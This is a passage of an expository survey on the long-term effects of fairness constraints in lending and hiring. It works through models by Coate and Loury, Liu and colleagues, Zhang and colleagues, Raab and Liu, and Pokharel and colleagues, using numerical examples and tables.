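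With egalitarian fairness and a gain of 75 points, the lender's loss was instead lowest when fairness had no weight. The cut-off for white applicants rose from around 600 to 700 as $\lambda$ approached 0.4, and because they were the large majority, the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants. The finding that fairness can offset its own cost therefore supports lending more to the worse-off group, but gives little support to demographic parity as lenders usually formulate it.

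The comparison measures the effect on applicants by their refusal rate, which can fall while their finances get worse. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above 67%. An unconstrained lender with a break-even point of 83% refuses some of these people, so a small fairness weight can help both them and the lender. A cut-off below 67% would reduce refusals further but lower the expected scores of the borrowers it admits below that point.

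As the previous section noted, the lender's loss can also mislead if it counts classification errors. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repaying and being refused leave a score unchanged and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. Both kinds of error count equally, so the lender breaks even on a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying. A default might lower such a borrower's chance of repaying to 20%. If the lender refuses them now, it has a 50% chance of being wrong about them next time. If it accepts them, there is a 50% chance that they default, after which it can refuse them and be wrong only 20% of the time. Accepting them therefore lowers the lender's expected error rate next time from 50% to 35%, because defaulting turns some borrowers into reliably bad risks.

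The simulation supported this. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell, and the lender's accuracy improved. When the loss counted only profits and losses on loans made, the same policies did not improve the lender's results. Measured fairness can also improve when people are harmed. One variant of equal opportunity counts only the refusal of people who would have repaid as unfair. If refusal harms people more than default does, a stricter cut-off can lower this measure of unfairness, because some of the people refused stop being qualified and are no longer counted.

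## Theory: when people decide whether to become qualified

In the previous section, borrowers' scores change only after a lender decides whether to give them a loan. People can also respond before a decision, by considering whether studying or training is worthwhile given how an employer or lender is likely to treat them. Economists modelled this long before computer scientists did. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether the gains that minorities make under hiring quotas would outlast the quotas. Their answer depends on whether a quota makes the favoured group more or less inclined to acquire skills.

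### The incentive to qualify

In this model, employers assign each worker either to a routine job that anyone can do or to a demanding job that pays more. Everyone wants the demanding job, but only people who have invested in skills beforehand can do it well. The cost of investing, $c$, varies from person to person. Employers can't see who has invested, but they can see each worker's group and a test score, which tends to be higher for qualified workers. They give the demanding job to workers who score above a cut-off.

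Let $\omega$ be the value of the better job to a worker. As before, $\beta_g^+$ and $\beta_g^-$ are group $g$'s acceptance rates among qualified and unqualified people. A worker who invests can expect $\omega\beta_g^+ - c$, and one who doesn't can expect $\omega\beta_g^-$. Investing therefore pays when

$$c \le \omega\,(\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-)$$

If $F(c)$ is the share of workers whose cost is at most $c$, the group's qualification rate is

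$$Q_g = F\big(\omega\,(\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-)\big)$$

A worker's incentive to invest depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified workers, not on how high those rates are. An employer that accepts everyone or nobody gives workers no reason to invest. Between these extremes, the incentive has a single peak, where the cut-off equals the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified workers. Lowering the cut-off strengthens the incentive if the cut-off is above this score and weakens it if the cut-off is already below.

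Employers' beliefs about a group can then become self-fulfilling. An employer who thinks that few members of a group are qualified will doubt a middling score and set a stricter cut-off. If the stricter cut-off weakens members' incentive to become qualified, fewer of them invest, and the employer's belief proves correct. As a result, two groups with identical abilities and costs can settle at different qualification rates. No single employer can break the pattern, because workers respond to the treatment they expect from employers in general.

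For example, suppose a test has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Unqualified workers get an unclear result 20% of the time and fail 80% of the time. An employer gains 2 from a qualified worker in the demanding job and loses 3 on an unqualified one, so it loses on average by accepting unclear results unless at least half of the group is qualified. The job is worth 0.7 to workers, and their costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

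If employers accept unclear results from group A, the incentive is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56, so 56% of A qualify, which justifies the employers' optimism. If they reject unclear results from group B, the incentive is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0) = 0.49, so only 49% of B qualify, which justifies their pessimism.

### The patronizing equilibrium

Coate and Loury modelled affirmative action as demographic parity, a rule that employers must give the demanding job to the same share of each group. In the example, employers accept about 65% of A and 34% of B without the rule. Suppose that B makes up 5% of workers. Employers could close the gap by rejecting workers in A with unclear results, losing an average of 0.28 on each, or by accepting workers in B who failed, losing 3 on each. Because A is 19 times as large, employers would have to reject 19 workers in A to narrow the gap as much as accepting one more in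 B would. Those 19 rejections would lose them about 5.3, so they lose less by accepting a worker who failed.

Employers therefore accept everyone in B who passes or gets an unclear result, and about one in seven of those who fail. An unqualified worker in B now has a 31% chance of getting the job, up from zero. The incentive falls to 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.483, so slightly fewer people invest, employers have to accept more failures to meet the quota, and the incentive falls again. The process settles here:

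| | B without a quota | B with the quota | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if qualified | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if unqualified | 0% | 37% | 20% |
| Difference | 70 points | 63 points | 80 points |
| Qualification rate | 49% | 44% | 56% |
| Share in the demanding job | 34% | 65% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. Demographic parity holds exactly, but employers still believe, correctly, that B is less qualified. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would again reject applicants with unclear results, and B's share of demanding jobs would fall back to 34%.

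If the aim is equal qualification, the quota has backfired. It has still improved access to good jobs, since every worker in B has a better chance of the demanding job than before, whether or not they invest. The model holds wages fixed, so employers cannot respond by paying less. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) found in a laboratory test that participants invested more than the patronizing equilibrium predicts, which gives some reason to doubt that people would respond this strongly.

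### When a quota removes the stereotype

The same quota can also work as its supporters hope. In this example, the test and group sizes are unchanged, but the job is worth 0.55 and employers gain as much from a qualified worker as they lose on an unqualified one. Unclear results are now worth accepting when at least 40% of a group is qualified. Without a quota, the qualified share can settle at 44% in A and 38.5% in B.

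Under the quota, employers again accept unclear results and some failures from B. Accepting the unclear results raises the difference in acceptance rates from 70 points to 80, and accepting the failures lowers it by only about 7 points at first, compared with 11 in the earlier example. The incentive therefore rises, more people in B invest, and employers need to accept fewer failures to fill the quota. B's qualification rate rises to 44%. Employers would then treat the groups alike even without the quota, so the government can remove it without changing the outcome.

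With this test and these costs, the outcome depends on whether A's qualification rate is above one half. For each qualified worker B lacks, employers hire someone from B who failed the test. When most of a group is qualified, few people fail, so each of these hires greatly raises an unqualified worker's chance of being hired.

In the general case, Coate and Loury show that a quota removes the stereotype if lowering the cut-off always raises the share of a group that employers accept, once workers have responded to the change. Equal acceptance rates then require equal cut-offs, which give both groups equal incentives to invest. The condition fails when a lower cut-off discourages so many people from investing that employers end up accepting a smaller share. As a rough guide, a quota will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has invested, or if the average worker would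 not find investing worthwhile even when the incentive is strongest. Removing the stereotype doesn't guarantee an improvement, because group A may fall to group B's level.

Equal opportunity would do better than demographic parity in this model. Qualified workers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so accepting the same share of qualified workers from each group means using the same cut-off. In the first example, employers would accept unclear results from both groups, and B's qualification rate would rise to 56%. Coate and Loury considered requiring employers to treat equal scores equally, but ruled it out because a regulator would have to see everything that an employer sees. An auditor could check for equal treatment more easily in an algorithm than in a manager's judgement.

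They also compared two subsidies. Paying workers in B a bonus for getting the demanding job raises $\omega$, which strengthens the incentive at any given cut-off. Paying employers to promote workers in B lowers the cut-off, and a large enough payment can push it past the peak and leave B less qualified than before. The bonus for workers fails if employers accept nobody from B, because the difference in acceptance rates is then zero and no bonus can make investing worthwhile. In that case, a quota may be the only one of these policies that can help.

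Real groups may also start out unequal, for example because worse schools make it harder for people in B to qualify. Even a modest quota then widens the gap in qualifications if both groups' cut-offs are already below the peak. If both are above it, the quota narrows the gap.

### When the same score means different things

Using one cut-off for everyone equalises incentives only if scores are equally informative about both groups. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, an institution fits a single classifier to all applicants without a fairness constraint. People invest if $\omega(\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-)$ exceeds their cost, the institution refits the classifier to the new population, and the process repeats.

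If some classifier can identify every qualified person in both groups, retraining leads to the best possible result, in which everyone whose cost is below $\omega$ invests. Trouble begins when a perfect rule exists for each group but not for both together. Suppose that qualified people in group A score above 50 out of 100 and unqualified people score below 50, while in group B the dividing line is 75. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The groups are the same size, the job is worth 0.5, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer gains as much from a qualified worker as it loses on an unqualified one. Three common cut-offs are possible equilibria:

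| Cut-off | Difference in acceptance rates, A | A's qualification rate | Difference in acceptance rates, B | B's qualification rate | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 points | 50% | 67 points | 33% | Yes |
| 60 | 80 points | 40% | 80 points | 40% | No |
| 75 | 50 points | 25% | 100 points | 50% | Yes |

At a cut-off of 50, a third of B's unqualified members get the job anyway, so fewer people in B qualify. At 75, the employer rejects half of A's qualified members, so fewer people in A qualify. The equal outcome at 60 does not last. If slightly more people in A qualify, the employer loses more by rejecting them, so it lowers the cut-off to 50 and keeps it there. Which group ends up behind depends on where the process started.

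The process may also never settle. In a version with many features instead of one score, Liu, Wilson and colleagues found that an institution keeps switching rules if it loses more on a bad acceptance than it gains from a good one. It picks the rule that suits whichever group is less qualified, and that group's members then invest more while the other group falls behind.

They analysed two remedies. The first, decoupling, fits a separate classifier for each group. In the example, the employer would use a cut-off of 50 for A and 75 for B, and half of each group would qualify. Decoupling never lowers a group's qualification rate when a perfect rule exists for each group. When no such rule exists, a group with its own classifier can fall into the kind of trap Coate and Loury described, where a strict rule and a low qualification rate sustain each other. A common classifier might have prevented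 this.

The other remedy is to subsidise the cost of qualifying. A subsidy always creates an equilibrium in which the group that receives it has a higher qualification rate, although retraining may not reach that equilibrium.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues tried both remedies in a simulation based on the 2003 credit-score data. They treated the ability to repay as something people invest in, and chose the distribution of investment costs themselves. With costs spread evenly, decoupling raised the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, all by less than three percentage points. With costs bunched around two values, the effects were much larger, and some starting points left one group far less qualified than under a common classifier. Subsidies for Black borrowers generally raised their qualification rate, but large ones lowered the rates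 of other groups. Under the largest subsidies, the decoupled process entered a cycle, and Black borrowers' average rate over it fell. They warn against treating these results as policy recommendations, since a borrower can default because of an economic shock that no investment would have prevented.

An institution that predicted how people would respond to its rule would not necessarily choose a better one. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) studied a designer who commits to a rule knowing how it will change people's behaviour. If the designer wants only accuracy, the best rule may reward *low* scores. This discourages compliance, the behaviour the rule is meant to detect, and a population in which hardly anyone complies can be easier to classify. Such a designer may encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in another. Penn and Patty show that other goals,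 such as requiring that a minimum share of the people accepted have complied, rule out this difference between groups.

### When the decision itself changes people

The models so far assume that people know the rule and calculate. Xueru Zhang, Ruibo Tu and colleagues needed neither assumption in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* They gave each group four probabilities, which describe how likely a person is to be qualified next time, given whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepts them. Write $T_{yd}$ for the probability when current qualification is $y$ and the decision is $d$, with 1 for qualified or accepted and 0 otherwise. A group's qualification rate then changes according to

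$$Q_{t+1} = (1-Q_t)\big[T_{00}(1-\beta^-) + T_{01}\beta^-\big] + Q_t\big[T_{10}(1-\beta^+) + T_{11}\beta^+\big]$$

Acceptance can make a person more or less likely to be qualified later. A loan or a college place may give someone the resources to become or remain qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also make further effort seem unnecessary, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. The leg-up effect dominates if $T_{01} \ge T_{00}$ and $T_{11} \ge T_{10}$, and lack of motivation dominates if both inequalities are reversed.

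A small example shows why this matters for fairness constraints. Suppose a lender can tell exactly who is qualified. Whether a person is qualified in the next period depends only on their group and the lender's decision. Group B is a small minority, so the lender satisfies demographic parity by raising B's acceptance rate to match group A's.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone in A is qualified next time, if accepted / if refused | 68% / 48% | 52% / 72% |
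| Chance that someone in B is qualified next time, if accepted / if refused | 44% / 24% | 16% / 36% |
| Qualification rates without a constraint | A 60%, B 30% | A 60%, B 30% |
| Qualification rates under demographic parity | A 60%, B 36% | A 60%, B 24% |

Before the constraint, the two columns have the same qualification and acceptance rates, so no one could tell them apart from a snapshot of the population. The constraint makes the lender accept 60% of B instead of 30%. In the leg-up case, being accepted adds 20 percentage points to a person's chance of being qualified, so accepting another 30% of the group raises B's qualification rate by six points. In the other case, being accepted subtracts 20 points, so the rate falls by six. The 30-point gap in qualification rates between the groups narrows to 24 points in the leg-up case and widens to 36 in the other.

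Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their proof covers groups that have the same distribution of features, given qualification, but respond differently to decisions. If the process has a single equilibrium, neither constraint can widen the gap in the leg-up case or narrow it in the lack-of-motivation case.

The results are more mixed when the groups' features differ. If two groups would have ended up equally qualified without a constraint, either constraint makes them unequal. Zhang and colleagues also considered groups that respond alike, where qualified people have the same features in both groups but unqualified people in B tend to have lower scores than those in A. If the leg-up effect dominates and the institution gains enough from each good decision, equal opportunity narrows the gap. Demographic parity may also narrow it,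 or it may leave A less qualified than B.

Some gaps remain under any acceptance rule. In the leg-up example, A's qualification rate would be 48% if the lender refused everyone and 68% if it accepted everyone. B's would be between 24% and 44%. These ranges don't overlap, so no choice of cut-offs can make the groups equally qualified. Improving the probabilities themselves can close the gap, for example by supporting people after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four probabilities for a group raises its eventual qualification rate.

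They tested the model on two real datasets, but had to assume the probabilities in both. For the credit-score data, they assumed that the leg-up effect dominates. When white and Black borrowers responded alike, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity did so only for some of the probabilities they tried. When Black borrowers were less likely to become or remain able to repay, the gap in repayment rates was larger.

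The other dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Here "acceptance" means imprisonment and "qualification" means reoffending, and the test compared cut-offs, not fairness constraints. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, imprisoning fewer people lowered reoffending in 99% of the cases that settled. When they assumed the opposite, imprisoning more people lowered reoffending in every case that settled, but 29% of the cases under the standard cut-off never settled. The data made the starting points and features realistic, but the assumptions determined the direction of the effect.

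### What decides the direction, and what can be measured

In Coate and Loury's model, the effect of lowering a group's cut-off depends on whether it is above or below the point where the incentive to become qualified peaks. An institution could find this peak by estimating how common each score is among qualified and among unqualified people, but it usually learns the outcomes only of people it accepts. Liu, Wilson and colleagues note that it can in theory correct for this by also accepting a small random sample of the people it would otherwise reject, and reweighting the data accordingly. It could use the same data to check whether a near-perfect classifier exists for each group, and so whether decoupling is safe.

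In Zhang and colleagues' model, the direction of the effect depends on how acceptance changes a person's later qualification. An institution could estimate this by accepting some applicants near the cut-off at random and following up everyone, including those it refused. It would need separate estimates for qualified and unqualified people in each group, because the two may respond in opposite directions. When they do, small changes in the probabilities of being qualified later can reverse the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues say that these probabilities can be extremely hard to measure. The estimates may also stop being valid once a constraint is in force. The model treats the probabilities as fixed, but people who see that their group's cut-off has fallen may put less effort into becoming qualified before the institution decides on their case, as they do in the patronizing equilibrium.

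The value of being accepted and the cost of qualifying are even harder to observe, because they depend on what people believe. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) modelled a contest in which two groups have the same abilities and face the same selection rule, but one group expects to gain less from being selected, for instance because of lower pay. Its members make less effort and win fewer places. Equalized odds would not close such a gap, because it makes $\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-$ the same in both groups, which leads to equal qualification rates only if $\omega$ and the distribution of costs are also the same. An employer could learn about these quantities by varying a bonus or a training subsidy and counting how many more people qualify, provided that people weigh costs and benefits rather than simply copy peers who have done well.

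## Theory: when people copy the success of their peers

People can respond to a lender's decisions by copying whichever friends and neighbours seem to be doing well, rather than by weighing costs and benefits. Raab and Liu modelled this behaviour to find out whether groups that differ only in their starting qualification rates would become equal over time. If the lender uses one cut-off for everyone, the gap generally persists, even though that rule satisfies equalized odds in every round. In the paper's main example, demographic parity widens the gap, and separate cut-offs that maximise profit in each group close it. That ranking depends heavily on the payoffs Raab and Liu chose.

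### The lender and the imitators

A bank offers the same loan to several isolated communities, and everyone applies in every round. Qualified people repay. The distribution of credit scores among qualified people is the same in every community, as is the distribution among unqualified people, so the communities differ only in size and qualification rate.

The lender knows how likely people with each score are to repay, and it chooses the most profitable cut-off $\varphi$. If it uses a common cut-off, this solves

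$$\frac{q_1(\varphi)}{q_0(\varphi)} = \xi\,\frac{1-Q}{Q}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ describe how common a score is among qualified and unqualified people, and $Q$ is the qualification rate of the whole population. $\xi$ is the lender's loss from accepting an unqualified person divided by its gain from accepting a qualified one, both measured relative to refusing that person. As $Q$ rises, the lender lowers its cut-off. The lender recalculates the cut-off each round on the latest population, so this is a case of repeated retraining.

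Between rounds, people may change whether they are qualified. Let $W_1$ be the average payoff to qualified people and $W_0$ the average payoff to unqualified people. A group's next qualification rate is then

$$Q_g' = \frac{Q_g W_1}{Q_g W_1 + (1-Q_g)\,W_0}$$

This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how successful strategies spread. One way to read it is that everyone picks a member of their own group to copy, and is more likely to pick someone with a high payoff. A strategy spreads if it has a higher payoff than the alternative, but a rare strategy spreads slowly because there are few people to copy it from. Chen and colleagues tested their bound on a population simulated with the same model.

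Raab and Liu give two examples of how this might happen. Someone whose friend qualified for a loan and now runs a small business may start building a credit history. Someone whose unqualified neighbours get loans anyway, and seem to do well by speculating with the money, may decide that becoming qualified isn't worth the effort.

### Why a common cut-off preserves the gap

The replicator equation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of qualified people for each unqualified one:

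$$\frac{Q_g'}{1-Q_g'} = \frac{W_1}{W_0}\times\frac{Q_g}{1-Q_g}$$

A common cut-off satisfies equalized odds here because scores depend on qualification and not on group. So $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the same in every group, and each round multiplies every group's odds by the same factor. If group A's odds start 3.5 times as high as group B's, they stay 3.5 times as high.

Raab and Liu's main simulation uses these payoffs for applicants:

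| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Qualified | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people. The groups are the same size. Because $\xi$ is 0.8, the lender accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44%.

Suppose that 30% of group B and 60% of group A start out qualified. At the common cut-off of −0.01, the lender accepts 84% of qualified people and 16% of unqualified people. The average payoff is slightly higher for the unqualified (0.97) than for the qualified (0.92), so B's qualification rate falls to 29% and A's to 59%. As both rates fall, the lender raises its cut-off, which makes it harder for unqualified people to get a loan. The rates stop falling when the cut-off reaches about 0.03, where the two strategies have the same payoff. By then 28%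 of B and 58% of A are qualified, and the gap is still almost 30 percentage points.

Raab and Liu prove that a population that starts unequal and settles where the two strategies are equally successful stays unequal. The gap can disappear only if both groups become entirely qualified or entirely unqualified. Equalized odds therefore doesn't guarantee long-term fairness, even when the groups respond identically and the lender never looks at group membership.

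A universal subsidy, which lowers the cut-off for everyone, doesn't solve the problem either. Raab and Liu show that a small subsidy can change the gap while it lasts, but that the population returns to its earlier state when the subsidy ends. They suggest that a large temporary subsidy might have a permanent effect. But in their model, no common cut-off can change the ratio of the groups' odds, so if the average qualification rate returns to its old level, each group's rate does too.

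### Three policies compared

Raab and Liu compared the common cut-off with demographic parity and with a policy they call *laissez-faire*, in which the lender picks the most profitable cut-off for each group. An unconstrained lender that can see group membership would choose separate cut-offs, because the same score is a better sign of repayment in a group where more people are qualified.

These are the results of one round from the same starting point:

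| Policy | Cut-off for B / A | Unqualified people accepted in B / A | Next qualification rate in B / A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.46 / 0.33 | 30% / 9% | 20% / 69% | 49 points |
| Common cut-off | −0.01 / −0.01 | 16% / 16% | 29% / 59% | 30 points |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.31 / −0.31 | 9% / 25% | 38% / 50% | 12 points |

Demographic parity requires the lender to accept about 49% of each group. Only 30% of group B is qualified, so the lender has to accept many unqualified people there. The average payoff for unqualified people in B rises to 1.70, compared with 0.96 for qualified people, so others copy the unqualified. In group A, the lender uses a stricter cut-off and rejects most unqualified applicants. The payoff there is 0.87 for qualified people and 0.59 for unqualified people, so more people become qualified.

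The lender then retrains. With fewer qualified people in B, it must accept a larger share of B's unqualified members to keep acceptance rates equal. That share is 30% in the first round, 41% in the second and 57% in the third. After three rounds, 3% of B and 85% of A are qualified. Over further rounds of the calculation, B's qualification rate approaches zero and A's settles at about 88%, while the lender accepts roughly three quarters of each group. This is an extreme form of the patronizing equilibrium described in the previous section.

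Raab describes this as "unintentionally selecting" for non-qualification. The lender aims only to make a profit and equalise acceptance rates, but its rule determines which strategy is more successful in each group, much as an environment determines which traits spread in an animal population.

Separate cut-offs have the opposite effect because the lender is stricter with the less qualified group. In B, an unqualified person has only a 9% chance of a loan, so being qualified has a larger advantage and becomes more common. In A, the lender is more lenient and qualification declines. After another round, the qualification rates are 41% and 46%, and both groups end up at about 43%.

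Demographic parity backfires in this example, by the definition used here, because it widens the gap in qualification rates while the unconstrained policy closes it. The common cut-off also leaves a gap that would otherwise have closed, and Raab writes that equalized odds "arguably does more harm than good". But the unconstrained policy looks the worst of the three at the start. It accepts 29% of B and 64% of A, and it refuses a quarter of B's qualified members but less than a tenth of A's. The policy makes qualification more attractive to people in B, but it also harms those in B who already repay their debts.

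Whether B is worse off under demographic parity also depends on what the payoffs measure. In the first round, the average payoff in B is 1.48 under demographic parity, 0.96 under a common cut-off and 0.69 under separate cut-offs. If these numbers measured welfare, demographic parity would be the best policy for B, and would remain so even once almost nobody in B was qualified. Raab and Liu interpret the numbers more cautiously, as each strategy's success in spreading. They judge policies by qualification rates because they presume that repayment is good for society. However, a critic could fairly ask why people would keep copying a strategy that left them worse off.

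### How much depends on the payoffs

Raab and Liu argue that their model gives fairness interventions an unusually good chance of working. The groups differ only in their starting rates, so any reasonable intervention should succeed "here, if anywhere". That argument holds for how the model treats groups, but the payoffs are much less favorable to demographic parity. A loan adds 5.4 to an unqualified person's payoff and only 0.5 to a qualified person's. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, a good job is worth the same to everyone who gets it.

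Suppose an accepted unqualified person receives 1.0, the same as an accepted qualified person, instead of 5.5. The lender's cut-offs don't change in the first round, because they depend only on its own payoffs and the current qualification rates. Under demographic parity, B's qualification rate now rises from 30% to 53%, and A's rises from 60% to 88%. With these payoffs, qualified people do better at every cut-off, so both groups eventually become fully qualified under all three policies, including demographic parity, which trapped B under the original payoffs.

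Demographic parity still slows the rise in B's qualification rate. After one round, 62% of B would be qualified under a common cut-off and 67% under separate ones. Demographic parity is therefore the worst of the three policies for B's qualification rate in the first round with either payoff. But it lowers B's rate in that round only if an accepted unqualified person receives more than about 3.0, three times what an accepted qualified person receives. That might be realistic where borrowers can default with few consequences, but it is less plausible where a default shuts them out of credit for years.

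The success of separate cut-offs also depends on the payoffs Raab and Liu chose, which guarantee a single, stable average qualification rate under a common cut-off. With separate cut-offs, each group behaves like a whole population with its own lender, so each must reach that same rate.

Other payoffs that satisfy the model's assumptions create a tipping point instead. Suppose becoming qualified requires a large investment and is worthwhile only with a loan. Qualified people receive 0 if rejected and 1.0 if accepted, while unqualified people receive 0.8 and 0.9. Under a common cut-off, qualification spreads if more than about 39% of the population is already qualified, and dies out otherwise. The table shows each group's qualification rate after one round from the same starting point, for all three sets of payoffs.

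| Policy | Raab and Liu's payoffs, B / A | Accepted unqualified people receive 1.0, B / A | Tipping point, B / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 20% / 69% | 53% / 88% | 32% / 58% |
| Common cut-off | 29% / 59% | 62% / 85% | 31% / 61% |
| Separate cut-offs | 38% / 50% | 67% / 82% | 29% / 62% |

In the last column the ranking is reversed. With separate cut-offs, B starts below the tipping point and A above it, so B eventually becomes entirely unqualified and A entirely qualified. A common cut-off depends on the average rate of 45%, which is high enough for both groups to become fully qualified. Both groups also become fully qualified under demographic parity, which narrows the gap from the first round because the lower cut-off in B makes it safer for its members to invest in becoming qualified. B's decline under separate cut-offs is what Liu, Wilson and colleagues warned could happen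 with decoupled classifiers.

The model therefore shows that demographic parity can backfire between groups with no inherent differences, but not that it usually does. Applying the result to a real lender would require knowing how much people think a loan is worth to peers who repay it and to peers who default. Raab and Liu did not estimate these payoffs, but they asked whether future work could compare the model's predictions with historical records of how institutions allocated resources.

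### How isolated the groups must be

People in the model copy only members of their own group. Raab and Liu call this their "most tenuous" assumption and conjecture that even fairly weak exchange between groups would lead to long-term fairness in their default setting, which has a common cut-off.

A small extension of the worked example supports these claims. Suppose that after each round, 5% of the people in each group copy the strategy of a random member of the other group. This shrinks the gap between the groups by a tenth each round. Under a common cut-off, nothing pushes the groups apart, so the gap halves in about seven rounds and eventually disappears.

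With Raab and Liu's payoffs, demographic parity would still widen the gap under the same amount of contact. After one round, the gap would grow from 30 points to 44, instead of to 49 without contact. To stop it from widening in that round, almost 20% of people would have to copy someone from the other group. So the isolation assumption matters more for the claim that gaps persist under a common cut-off than for the claim that demographic parity can widen them.

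Isolation also determines what counts as a group, since Raab and Liu define groups by who learns from whom. They point out that these groups may not match race or sex. Men and women, for instance, often share households and know each other's finances, so a lender that equalises acceptance rates between them may not be dealing with two separate groups in this sense. Raab and Liu leave open whether treating demographic groups differently could itself create separate groups of peers, as people learn that only the experience of their own demographic group is relevant to them.

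Economists who model peer influence in other ways find that gaps can survive some contact between groups. In *Group Inequality* (2014), Bowles, Loury and Sethi studied how segregated social networks affect people's incentives to invest in skills. In their model, inequality can persist without differences in ability, barriers to credit or discrimination by employers, and it can grow from a negligible initial difference. More integration may make this inequality unstable. In *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects* (2003), Chaudhuri and Sethi assumed that employers judge workers partly by their group and that a person's neighbourhood affects the cost of acquiring skills. As long as negative stereotypes persist, integration raises skill levels in the disadvantaged group and lowers them in the advantaged one. These models cast doubt on the idea that a little contact is always enough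 to close a gap, because in them peers affect the cost of acquiring skills as well as providing an example to copy.

More contact between groups may not be better at every stage. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) models people who choose between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university. Nobody knows at first how much the risky option is worth, and its cost varies from person to person. Each generation sees what its friends in the previous generation chose and whether the choice worked out. Homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, has two opposing effects. Friends from the same group are more likely to face similar costs, so their experience is more relevant. But if nobody in the group has tried the risky option, members with few outside friends may never learn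 that it is worthwhile.

Which effect is stronger depends on how many friends a person has. Suppose the risky option is worthwhile, but the only people whose success would show this are half the members of the other group. If 90% of a person's friends come from their own group, each friend has a 5% chance of being one of these people. Someone with three friends then has a 14% chance of knowing at least one, and someone with 30 friends has a 79% chance. Aybas and Jackson find that homophily hampers learning in sparse networks and improves it in sufficiently dense ones. They suggest that an underrepresented group may benefit most from mentors in the other group early on, and from mentors in its own group later.

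Their result limits Raab and Liu's conjecture less than it first appears to. Raab and Liu assume that, under a common cut-off, qualifying benefits people equally in every group, so the success of someone outside the group is as informative as the success of someone inside it. If the burden of qualifying differs between groups, people who copy outsiders may adopt a strategy that does not suit them.

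### Gaps that begin by chance

Raab and Liu explain how a gap can persist but take the initial gap as given. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gap can arise between groups that start out identical, even if every round of decisions is meritocratic.

Pokharel and colleagues use college admission as their example. Each of two groups has $N$ members, who are either high or low types, and the college can admit a share $\alpha$ of the total population. It admits high types before low types, fills every place, and gives people of the same type the same chance of admission regardless of group. They prove that only one non-random rule does all of this, and it satisfies equalized odds in every round.

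Anyone who attends college becomes or remains a high type with probability $p$. A high type who does not attend remains one with a much smaller probability, and a low type who does not attend remains a low type. The next generation then inherits the population's types.

On average, the groups converge to the same share of high types, $\alpha p$. If the college has places for 30% of people and 90% of those admitted become high types, that share is 27%. But chance keeps creating gaps between the groups, and the gaps tend to be larger when the groups are small. In simulations with 100 people in each group and places for 10% of them, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged close to 10 percentage points. With about 10 people in each group, nearly all the high types could at times come from one group.

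These gaps fade, but may fade slowly. With the same 30% capacity and 90% success rate, a gap near the long-run average shrinks by about 14% per generation and halves in roughly five. If college succeeded with 99% of students, halving the gap would take about 48 generations. A more effective college preserves an advantage for longer because fewer of the people who are ahead fall back.

Gaps persist in Raab and Liu's model because people copy their peers, and those in a less qualified group have fewer qualified peers to copy. Gaps fade here because a person's prospects depend on their own type and whether they are admitted, but not directly on how successful the rest of their group is. Memory alone is therefore not enough to sustain a gap between groups that respond identically; the group's current state must also affect its members' chances.

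Pokharel and colleagues added such an effect in a second version of the model. Whichever group has more high types gives a small bonus, $\varepsilon$, to its members who miss out on college: it raises their chance of becoming or remaining high types. The bonus stands for the help of a better-connected network, such as people who prefer to hire from their own group. Now a lead that arose by luck becomes permanent. With a bonus of three percentage points, and the same capacity and success rate as before, solving the model's equations gives about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. Above a threshold of

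$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}$$

which is 15 percentage points in this case, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places at all.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic simulation, in which ability varied continuously and the college admitted the most able applicants. Each group had 500 people, and college raised a student's ability by 1.0 on average. Without a bonus, each group won about half the places. When the leading group's rejected applicants received an average bonus of only 0.06, that group won about 60% of places in the long run. With bonuses of 0.24 or more, it often won over 70%. Expanding the college reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

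The form of the bonus determines how easily a chance lead becomes permanent. In the theoretical model, a group that leads by one person receives the same bonus as a group that leads by hundreds. If the bonus were proportional to the lead, small gaps would fade unless the bonus were large enough. With 30% capacity and a 90% success rate, a 10-point lead would have to raise the chances of the leading group's rejected members by about two percentage points to last. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that luck matters little in university admissions, where the groups are large. Luck is a more plausible source of lasting gaps in promotions within a firm, or in fellowships with few recipients.

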